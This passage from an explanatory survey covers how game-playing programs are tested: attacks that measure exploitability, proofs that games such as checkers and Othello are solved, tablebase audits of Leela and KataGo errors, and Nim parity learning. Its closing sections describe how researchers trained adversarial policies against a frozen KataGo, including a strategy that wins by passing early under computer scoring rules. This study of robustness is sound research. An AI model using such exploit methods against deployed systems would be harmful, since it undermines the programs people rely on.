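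Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical. The attacker won most of its money with the simplest bets, such as a bet equal to the pot, even though the programs had prepared for them. DeepStack avoided grouping similar hands by recalculating from the actual cards at every turn. Local best response failed to beat it, and Moravčík and colleagues describe its strategy as substantially harder to exploit than those of the earlier programs.

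### Attackers that learn

Local best response depends on rules of thumb that make sense only in poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with a learned attacker that works in many games. If the tested program's policy stays fixed, the program behaves like part of the environment, so beating it becomes a single-player problem. The attacker trains much as AlphaZero did, but its search uses the tested program's policy for that program's moves instead of assuming that the program plays like the attacker. In games with hidden cards, the search samples those cards with the exact probabilities implied by how the program has played.

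Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker in seven small games where they knew the true exploitability. Against roughly trained policies, it found at least 94.9% of that value. They then tried it on two Go programs they had trained by AlphaZero's method. The first learned its value function from final results, as AlphaZero had, and the second learned from its own estimates 25 steps later. With both programs using 800 visits per move, the attacker won roughly 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second, even though the second won about 77% of games between the two programs.

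Those percentages depended heavily on how the attacker trained. In another experiment, Timbers and colleagues first trained it against an opponent limited to one visit per move, then raised the limit in stages to 800. They report that this raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* cites the same experiment and gives win rates of 90% against the program without search and 65% against it with 800 visits. It estimates that the program with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional. The program had not changed between the two experiments, so the earlier figures of 20% and 40% reflected the attacker's limits as much as the programs' strength.

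### What a failed attack leaves open

If an attacker wins by a wide margin, the program is exploitable, however badly the attacker would play against anyone else. A loss proves little, because a better attacker may exist. Lisý and Bowling found an example in a poker program that distinguished every hand but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. When local best response could use only those sizes, it lost 536 milliblinds per hand, although an exact best response with the same options would have won 90. When it could use 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

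Learned attackers can miss large weaknesses too. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a reconstruction of Slumbot, and it won 1,259 milliblinds per hand. Local best response had won up to 4,020 against the original Slumbot, so the more sophisticated method probably found less than a third of the possible winnings. A learned attacker also needs some wins to learn from, which is probably why starting with an easy opponent helped so much in Go.

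High exploitability does not show how hard a program's weakness is to find. In a game that can only be won or lost, a program that never varies its moves and has a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that resigns at once. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared a policy that always folds with a partly trained one. The two had almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the researchers' attacker had much more trouble learning to beat the partly trained one. Johanson and colleagues doubted that an opponent without a full copy of a poker program's policy could win as much as the exact calculation allows.

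For this reason, it can be useful to compare programs under the same attack. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, did this in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game built for programming competitions. Rubin's program searches before it moves, while the reigning champion, ByteRL, does not. One version of Rubin's program played about evenly with ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. An attacker trained against ByteRL settled at a win rate of 90%, but one trained in the same way against Rubin's program reached only 62%.

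Search may have removed some weaknesses, or it may only have made them harder for this kind of attacker to learn. Rubin ran the attack once against each version and gave the searching program a list of the cards in the attacker's deck, which it did not have in the even match.

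## What does it take to prove that play is perfect?

Proving that a program is unbeatable takes a strategy and a check of everything an opponent could do against it. Failed attempts to beat the program aren't enough. Cepheus came close to this standard in poker, and researchers have met it in several games of perfect information.

### One game and every game

Refereeing a finished game of 19 moves takes 19 checks, but checking that a position is won takes many more. The winner needs only one good move at each turn, but a proof has to include an answer to every legal reply, so it is a tree of moves. Suppose both players always have ten legal moves and the winner needs ten moves to win. The loser replies nine times along the way, so the proof covers 10^9 different games.

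Finding the proof can take longer still, because there are 10^19 possible games and the winner's good moves aren't known in advance. Alpha-beta search stops examining a move once it finds a good enough reply. If it always tries the best move first, it examines only about the square root of the total number of games.

### How the difficulty grows with the board

Complexity theory studies how fast this work grows as the board gets larger. It sorts problems into classes:

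- In NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A completed sudoku is a proof of this kind.
- In PSPACE, a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- In EXPTIME, a computer can find the answer in exponential time. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory.

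A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, review the results for deciding who wins from a given position on a board of any size:

| Game | Rule about long games | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, Othello | None needed | PSPACE-complete |
| Checkers, chess | Draw after a polynomial number of moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
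| Checkers, chess | No limit | EXPTIME-complete |
| Checkers, chess | No position may repeat | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go, Japanese rules | Ban on immediate recapture only | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go, Chinese rules | No position may repeat | Unknown |

Every move in Hex or Othello fills a space, so games are short. A program can search one line of play at a time and remember only that line, which takes little memory but a lot of time. Banning repetition guarantees that a game ends, but it makes the winner harder to determine because the legal moves then depend on all the earlier positions. For Go under Chinese rules, Bläser and Czerner proved that determining the winner is EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes a compact description of the earlier positions. The problem is still open when the input gives only the current position.

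If every won position in Hex had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal PSPACE, which complexity theorists think very unlikely. For the EXPTIME-complete games, provably no program can decide every position in polynomial time.

These theorems don't apply to a board of fixed size. Ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, so a program with a large enough table could settle any of them with one lookup. The theorems also concern the hardest positions, which may never arise in play. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved the EXPTIME result for chess in 1981, thought players would struggle to reach the positions in their proof.

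### What counts as solving a game

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the start, but not necessarily how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves the result from the start. It is strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise.

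Hex on large boards is only ultra-weakly solved: the first player is known to have a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show what it is. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so the first player would win too, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no winning strategy, and since Hex can't end in a draw, the first player must have one.

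### Working backwards

Retrograde analysis solves a game strongly by starting from finished positions and working backwards. For example, in one game two players take turns removing one, three or four stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing an empty pile has lost. Piles of 1, 3 and 4 are therefore wins for the player to move, who can empty them. From 2, the only legal move leaves 1, which the opponent wins, so 2 is a loss. Piles of 5 and 6 are wins because the player can reduce either to 2. From 7, every move leaves 6, 4 or 3, all of which the opponent wins, so 7 is a loss.

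| Stones left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Loses | Wins | Loses | Wins | Wins | Wins | Wins | Loses | Wins | Loses |
| Stones to take | – | 1 | – | 1 or 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – | 1 | – |

The whole table follows from two rules. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and lost if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. The same rules can check a finished table by comparing each entry with the entries one move away.

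In chess and checkers, positions can repeat because pieces can move back and forth. Any position that the two rules never mark as won or lost is a draw, because neither side can force a win. Repetition also makes the table harder to check, since false entries could justify each other in a circle. Recording the number of moves to the win prevents this, because each step must then bring the win closer.

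### Chess endgames

Endgame tablebases apply this method to chess positions with few pieces, counting the kings. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces and a promotion to one with fewer pawns, so the builders need those tables first. *Op1*, a post from the free chess site Lichess, explains that builders of eight-piece tables start with endings without pawns, then add one pawn at a time. For rook and three pawns against rook and pawn, a correct table depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce that to eight, but ignoring the rarer promotions would make some results wrong.

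As of 2026, tablebases cover all positions with up to seven pieces, except those where castling is still possible. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. Marc Bourzutschky has built tables for about 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, those in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until a capture occurs, so these positions can be solved without the rest of the eight-piece tables. The tables take up 63 tebibytes and include about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice.

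The complete eight-piece set is much further away. Ronald de Man, who helped produce the first free seven-piece set, has written a program that could in principle build the eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. But de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, did not expect it to be completed before the end of 2030.

A tablebase is exact only under the rules used to build it. Bourzutschky's tables omit the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so some positions they list as wins would be draws in a tournament.

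### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. James Allen solved it in 1988, and Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. John Tromp later stored the result of every position after eight moves, which let a program work out the result of any later position in seconds.

*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) produced the first complete table. It took 47 hours on one processor core and fills 89.6 gigabytes. To save space, Böck used binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of positions as networks of yes-or-no questions about the board. The program found all the positions that can arise after each number of moves, then worked backwards from the full board. The first player wins by starting in the centre, but against the best defence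 the win comes on move 41 of a possible 42. Böck's position counts matched Tromp's, and the results agreed with an earlier partial solution.

### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many for a table. Schaeffer and colleagues worked backward from the end of the game, a method called retrograde analysis, to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They compressed these results into a 237-gigabyte database. They then had to search forward from the start only until they reached positions in the database. Mandatory captures helped by removing pieces quickly.

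One program managed the proof and chose which positions to examine. Other programs tried to solve those positions, starting with a search by Chinook that usually gave only an estimate of who was ahead. The manager first treated any estimated lead above a modest threshold as a win, and any deficit of that size as a loss, and completed an outline of the proof on that assumption. It then kept raising the threshold and extending the proof wherever an estimate fell short, until the proof relied on no estimates.

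In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. The work began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings, because the others were duplicates or could not affect the result. The stored tree has about 10^7 positions, each of which represents a search of about 10^7 more, or about 10^14 in all.

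Schaeffer and colleagues verified the results as they went and had some of the computations independently repeated. They also argued that an isolated error 40 moves into the game would almost certainly not change the overall result. This argument is more reassuring about random faults than about a bug that makes the same mistake throughout the tree.

### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. It has roughly 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw:

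1. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting symmetrical ones once, and had a strong program called Edax estimate the result of each.
2. From these, Takizawa chose 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that the game is a draw.
3. To prove each prediction, another program selected positions with 36 empty squares for Edax to solve exactly. If a result contradicted its estimate, the program selected more.

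All 2,587 predictions were correct. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching about a billion positions for each, or 1.5 × 10^18 in total. Much of this work went into positions where one side seemed clearly ahead. A strong player would not have bothered to search them, but the proof could not rely on estimates of who was ahead.

Takizawa ran most of the computation on machines with error-correcting memory and published the code and results. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, reviewed Takizawa's changes to the program. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, Delorme (2023) approved the changes and said he was "pretty sure" that Edax's endgame solver was correct, having tested it on thousands of positions.

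The solution guarantees at least a draw from the start, but not that the program will take advantage of a blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposed an intermediate standard, which requires the best response to every position that can arise when at least one player has made no mistakes, and met it for Othello on a six-by-six board. The main search covered 43 billion positions, compared with 1.3 billion for a weak solution. An attempt to list all reachable positions ran out of storage after more than four trillion. A program needs only 97 million of the 43 billion positions to play perfectly, and the rest are included so that others can check the proof.

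Most games solved since Othello are much smaller. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) covers all 15,765,750 starting deals of a recent two-player game, a computation that took 92 minutes on 20 processor cores. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solves a reduced version of a single-player puzzle. Chess, with an estimated 10^40 to 10^50 positions, is still far from being solved. A five-by-five version of chess is a draw, and according to *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013), a person can check the entire proof.

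### Go on small boards

Most solutions of small Go boards used simplified rules about repetition. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solved boards of up to 30 points under the Chinese ban on repeating any earlier position. Under this ban, a result proved for a position may not hold when the search reaches that position through different moves, because different continuations may be illegal. The paper's program, Sanko, reuses a stored proof only if none of the positions the winner must create in it has already occurred. Repetitions that only take options away from the loser leave the proof valid. Without this reuse, one three-by-seven board took almost 6,000 times as much searching.

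The result of perfect play can depend on the rules. On a four-by-seven board, Black captures everything and wins by 28 points under the simplified rules, but wins by only 12 under the Chinese ban. Kharma and Schintke needed two proofs to establish the 12-point margin, one showing that Black still wins if White gets 11.5 extra points and another showing that White wins with 12.5. On five-by-five, Black wins the whole board. They estimate that solving six-by-six would take at least 10^14 search steps, or about 50 days on one of their 192-thread machines.

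Kharma and Schintke also tested how much errors matter by making Sanko accept 90,883 false results while it solved test positions. Only one of them changed the final answer, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about random faults. Other researchers can rerun Sanko's published code, but it doesn't produce a proof that a separate program could check.

### Learned guesses inside a proof

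Sanko uses a formula learned from its own earlier proofs to estimate which positions are likely wins. This reduced the search by a factor of 4.7 compared with searching without estimates. The formula affects only the order in which positions are examined, so a bad one would slow the search but could not change a result.

Solvers for life-and-death problems in Go, where the task is to determine whether a group of stones can avoid capture, use neural networks in the same way. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver guided by a network trained much like AlphaZero. A line of play counts as proved only when some of the stones are safe even if the opponent could play any number of moves in a row. The solver also works out which part of the board matters to each proof, so it can ignore moves elsewhere.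 It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each, while an earlier method that needed people to mark the relevant area had solved 11.

The network was sometimes wrong. In one problem, it gave a probability of 0.24 to a slow winning move and 0.13 to a quicker one. A version of the solver spent about 300,000 simulations on the slow move before proving that the quicker one worked. In another problem, the network misjudged the first two moves, but the search still proved a solution that the book had missed.

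The solver also found a second answer to a problem for which the book gives only one. The book lists this move as a failure because it leaves Black with less territory, but Black's stones survive, which was all the solver had to prove.

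## How accurate are learned evaluations where the right answer is known?

An exact solution can also serve as an answer key for programs that learned by playing themselves. It shows how often each program is wrong, including errors that both players make, while a match shows only which one is stronger. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that Romein and Bal used their solution of Awari, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, to check two leading programs. The programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, though people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

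### Leela against the tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nine endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They used every unique position in which the player to move could win or draw and at least one legal move would spoil that result. Leela chose one move in each position, and the move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

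Their main network was the strongest in its series up to May 2021. Playing its most probable move without any search, it made five mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions, and a short search removed all five. The table gives its mistakes in four-piece endings, where each side has a king and the piece named. The counts for longer searches come from the thesis by Haque (2021).

| Ending | Positions | No search | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
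|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

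Without search, the strong network was wrong in about one in 430 four-piece positions. The rate fell to one in 29,000 with 400 simulations and one in 230,000 with 1,600. Training mattered even more than search. An early network from the same series, after only 60 updates, was wrong in 10% of the positions without search. Using 1,600 simulations reduced its error rate to 0.39%, still higher than the strong network's 0.23% without search.

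These counts leave out moves that only delay the win. That makes sense for judging the result of perfect play, but a program could hold a won position forever without checkmating, and no mistake would be counted. Haque and colleagues left open how often Leela lengthens the path to mate and whether it would run into the 50-move rule.

### Which positions went wrong

Haque and colleagues sorted positions by "decision depth". For a won position, this is the number of single moves to checkmate with perfect play by both sides. For a drawn position, it is the longest such count after a losing move. Without search, the network made more mistakes at depths that few positions have, even when mate was close. Search corrected the mistakes at low depths. In a later talk, *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (2024), Haque, Husna and colleagues report that even a small search removed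 all errors at depths below 35.

A plausible explanation is that the network had seen few such positions in training, but the evidence is indirect because Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebases, not in Leela's self-play games. Drawn positions with a queen against a rook are also rare, and the network erred in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins in that ending.

Search can also replace a good move with a bad one. In one position, a pawn move won and a king move only drew. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 versus 0.348) but valued the position after the king move slightly more (0.146 versus 0.105). Because of those values, Leela's search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. It chose the pawn move consistently only after about 2,700, once the tree was deep enough to contain the win. In another position, both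 the network and the search ranked a drawing move first, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning one.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the audit to more endings, including 1% samples of six five-piece endings. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish made them in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Both engines ran at a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength. Leela also made 173 mistakes with a queen against a bare king, an ending in which the earlier audit's strong network had made none. The error rates therefore apply to particular networks and settings, not to AlphaZero's method in general.

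Some of the errors would surprise a human player. With a queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, but in only 57.5% of those it played correctly. Leela showed the opposite tendency, with figures of 51% and 58%.

### Half a point in Go

Go has no equivalent of endgame tablebases, since the board fills up instead of emptying. Late in a game, however, the remaining fights may be independent of one another. A solver can then analyse each area separately and combine the results. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 endgame puzzles by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point. They also tested versions of the puzzles with clearer boundaries between the areas, positions from perfect play of nine puzzles, and simplified versions of another. The table shows how often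 KataGo's strong network chose a correct move:

| Positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect play from nine puzzles | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have several correct moves. More search helped less reliably than in chess. As Husna and Müller raised the limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo never settled on that move, even after more than 200,000 visits, and estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% when the correct figure was 100%.

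Playing positions out gave similar results. From the perfect-play positions, the solver won all 120 games as White, and KataGo won 109 (90.8%). These tests are severe because a half-point error changes the winner. In most real games the margin is larger, and the same error would not change the winner.

Husna and Müller also distinguished between moves that keep the win and moves that gain the most locally. In one comparison of positions with a clear best local gain, KataGo kept the win in 97.6% but found the move with the largest gain in 85%. Like Leela's slower wins, a move that gains less but keeps the win doesn't change the result by itself.

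### A value of 0.99 for the losing side

Some misjudgements are much larger than half a point. Shih and colleagues compared their network's estimates with the proofs their solver found for life-and-death problems in Go. In one problem, Black can save a group of stones, but partway through the solution the network gave White a value of 0.99, an almost certain win. One move later, it still gave Black −0.61. In another problem, White can live by sacrificing three stones in the corner, but after the correct first move the network gave Black 0.99. The search eventually lowered that value to −0.95.

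Both problems use *ishinoshita*, or a shape much like it, in which a player lets the opponent capture some stones and then plays where those stones were. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data. Their network was small and trained on 2,946 life-and-death problems instead of whole games, so its errors are not evidence that KataGo would misjudge the same positions.

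### Nim and the exclusive-or rule

Rare patterns are one source of error. Another may be rules that are short but hard for a network to learn, such as the winning rule in Nim. In this game, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of five, six and seven heaps, with 1 counter in the first heap, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on.

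To find a winning move, write each heap in binary and check whether each column contains an odd or an even number of ones. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd (1) or even (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is the exclusive-or of the heaps, called the nim-sum. Here it is 1011 in binary, or 11 in decimal. The player to move loses against perfect play if the nim-sum is 0 and can otherwise win by making it 0. The player can do this only by reducing the heap of 9. The exclusive-or of 9 and 11 is 2, so the winning move is to take seven counters from that heap, leaving two.

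Zhou and Riis's network gave the winning move almost no probability and put 97.4% on taking eight counters, which loses. Its value estimate correctly rated taking eight as terrible, but the search still did not find the winning move. The published percentages imply that the search tried it only about nine times in more than four million simulations.

From the starting position of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the same network gave a probability of 97.9% to the only winning move, which is to take the whole heap of 9. The position it misplayed differs from the starting position by two counters. It can arise only if the first player opens with a losing move, which a trained program seldom does.

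The program got worse quickly as the board grew:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Winner judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, or chance |

On seven heaps, the policy was also barely better than random. Yet the program's Elo rating against its earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who gets the best result from the normal starting position, from an expert, who plays correctly from every position. In a game that starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, taking both counters from the larger heap wins, because every later move removes exactly one heap. A program that memorised this opening move would be a champion, even if it could not tell who was winning from any other position.

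### Why parity is hard to learn

Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column of the heap sizes written in binary, meaning whether the number of 1s in that column is odd or even. If every heap in Nim holds one counter or none, the player to move wins when the number of counters is odd. If one heap is hidden and equally likely to be full or empty, seeing the other heaps doesn't help you guess who is winning. In chess or Go, seeing half the board usually gives you some idea of who is ahead. Networks learn easily from such partial clues, which parity does not provide.

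Self-play makes accurate evaluations harder to learn because it labels a won position as lost whenever the player later makes a mistake and loses. Zhou and Riis report that their earlier experiments showed even a modest share of wrong labels can make a network's parity predictions no better than guessing.

Two control experiments support part of this explanation. Replacing the network with lookup tables on the five-heap board roughly doubled the policy's accuracy, to about 80%. But the tables were no better than the network at judging who was winning, so they helped only in choosing moves. Zhou and Riis then gave each player separate heaps, which removes the need for parity, and the network learned to play well within ten rounds. However, this version is also much easier in other ways, since the best policy is always to take one counter.

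Zhou and Riis did not test a wide range of network designs, and they trained with only 50 to 100 simulations per move. Their results therefore show that the AlphaZero method can fail on a simple game, but they don't show that every version of it must fail.

### Networks that can represent the rule

Later work separates whether a network can represent the rule from whether self-play can find it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were constructed directly instead of trained. A check of every possible reply showed that it never loses from any of the 448 winning positions with three heaps of up to seven counters.

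*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that one restricted type of network cannot always find the winning move on boards of arbitrary size. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and their weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range however large the board is. The paper shows that they can compute no more than AC⁰ circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates and cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long inputs. Ordinary networks don't have these restrictions, so the theorem alone does not explain the earlier failures.

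Giving the network the previous position as well can avoid this obstacle. If the nim-sum was 0 and the opponent reduces a heap from 5 to 1, the new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of 5 and 1, which is 4. The network only has to find the heap that changed, instead of combining all of them. Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and a million examples labelled with the correct moves. A network given both positions chose correctly more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 8% for one given only the current position.

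Even the second network learned in stages. After 23 passes through the data, it was right in 54% of the test positions, and all but two of its 46,206 wrong answers differed from the correct answer only in the lowest binary digit. This was a single training run in which the network was given the correct answers, so it does not show that self-play would find the rule.

Another approach is to read the heaps one at a time and keep a running nim-sum. Riis credits the idea to John Schulman, who had reported preliminary experiments with supervised training. Riis proves that it works for any number of heaps if the network takes more steps on larger boards. Zhou and Riis's network already read the board in sequence, though it received individual counters rather than binary numbers, so a suitable design was apparently not enough for self-play to discover the rule.

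### Chess without search

A network without search can play strong chess despite its errors. According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a Lichess account using only Leela's policy network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, far above most amateurs but clearly below the best humans. On tactical puzzles, the strongest Leela networks also did better than a network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained specifically to play without search.

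Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, applied a more basic test to another kind of searchless network. They trained 24 models to continue written records of random, human or engine games, and found that none always made legal moves. These models did not learn from self-play, and a legal move can still be a blunder, but the results show that an error rate can depend heavily on how the positions are chosen. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of attempts when the opponent played the legal moves to which the model assigned the highest probability, 67% when the opponent played random legal moves, and 97% when the opponent chose legal moves to provoke an error.

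### Positions with no answer key

A program that rarely errs in small endings may still err often in the middle game, where there are more pieces and the consequences of a move may lie beyond the search. Serious errors do occur there. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game against Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. *Chess AI* (2021) gives a composed puzzle in which Leela missed a forced mate after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of them devoted to a single capture. Puzzle composers look for positions that defeat ordinary judgement, so such puzzles can't be used to estimate how often Leela errs in normal play.

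Nobody knows the correct result of most middle-game positions, but in their talk, Haque and colleagues give a simple argument that the programs are imperfect. Under perfect play, every game from the same starting position would have the same result, whereas in self-play both sides sometimes win.

Researchers can also look for contradictions in a program's evaluations. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests Leela this way on 400,000 positions from recorded games. A position's value should stay the same when the board is mirrored, if the rules treat both versions alike, and when a player makes the only legal move, after adjusting for the change of turn. If the two evaluations disagree, at least one is wrong, but the test cannot detect an error that is the same in both.

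## How were superhuman Go programs beaten by weak players?

A program that makes errors in rare positions can still beat ordinary opponents, who seldom reach those positions. But an opponent trained to reach them can win almost every game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained two such opponents against KataGo, both of which lose to a novice. One beats KataGo only when it searches very little or not at all, but the other beats it even at settings where it plays far above human strength.

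### The rules that matter here

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

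A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for every stone on the board and one for every empty intersection surrounded only by its stones. White also gets a bonus for moving second (6.5 points in these experiments).

Human players agree which stones could not escape capture and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go leave out this step. Suppose White has walled off a region of 100 points with one hopeless black stone inside it. Human players would remove the stone and give White all 100 points. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the 99 empty points border both colours and count for nobody, so White has to capture the stone before the game ends. Wang and colleagues used a slightly more lenient version, which removed such stones automatically if the surrounding group would survive any number of enemy moves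 in a row.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Researchers train an adversarial policy to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim, rather than to play well in general. The idea came from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that had learned physical games through self-play. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without standing up. It fell and lay in contorted positions, and the runner moved badly even though it had a clear way past.

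Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. This made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games, so odd behaviour alone was not enough. The adversary trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

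Go looked like a harder target because KataGo is far stronger relative to people than those robots were, and it searches ahead before it moves. Timbers and colleagues had some success with a similar method against their own Go programs, but at lower levels of search.

Wang and colleagues' adversary also trains much as AlphaZero does, but against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. When it searches ahead, it samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. This takes little computation, but it assumes that KataGo never searches. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search for every simulated reply, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

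The adversary started with random weights and an easier opponent, an earlier version of KataGo without search. It moved on to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. For the second attack, Wang and colleagues then increased the strongest network's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

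### Winning by passing

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full, but most of KataGo's area counts for neither player because it still contains enemy stones. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

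Critics objected that a human referee would have awarded these games to KataGo. Some suggested that KataGo had passed early because it had learned, or was configured, to finish games the way people do. Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo pass as a person would, so its configuration does not explain the early passes. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it had trained on the rules used in these games at least as often as on any other set.

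The predictions of KataGo's network are the best evidence that it had made a mistake. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, the network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points, when it was one move from losing by about 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so the positions were not inherently hard to evaluate.

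These were real defeats in the game KataGo had trained to play, but they are weak evidence about Go as people play it. They also depended on KataGo searching very little. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional, and an attacker that placed stones at random along the edge won 45% of its games as White against it. With the more accurate simulation of KataGo's replies, the pass adversary won 88% of games against KataGo at 8 visits per move, 8% at 16 and none at 32. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

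### The circular group

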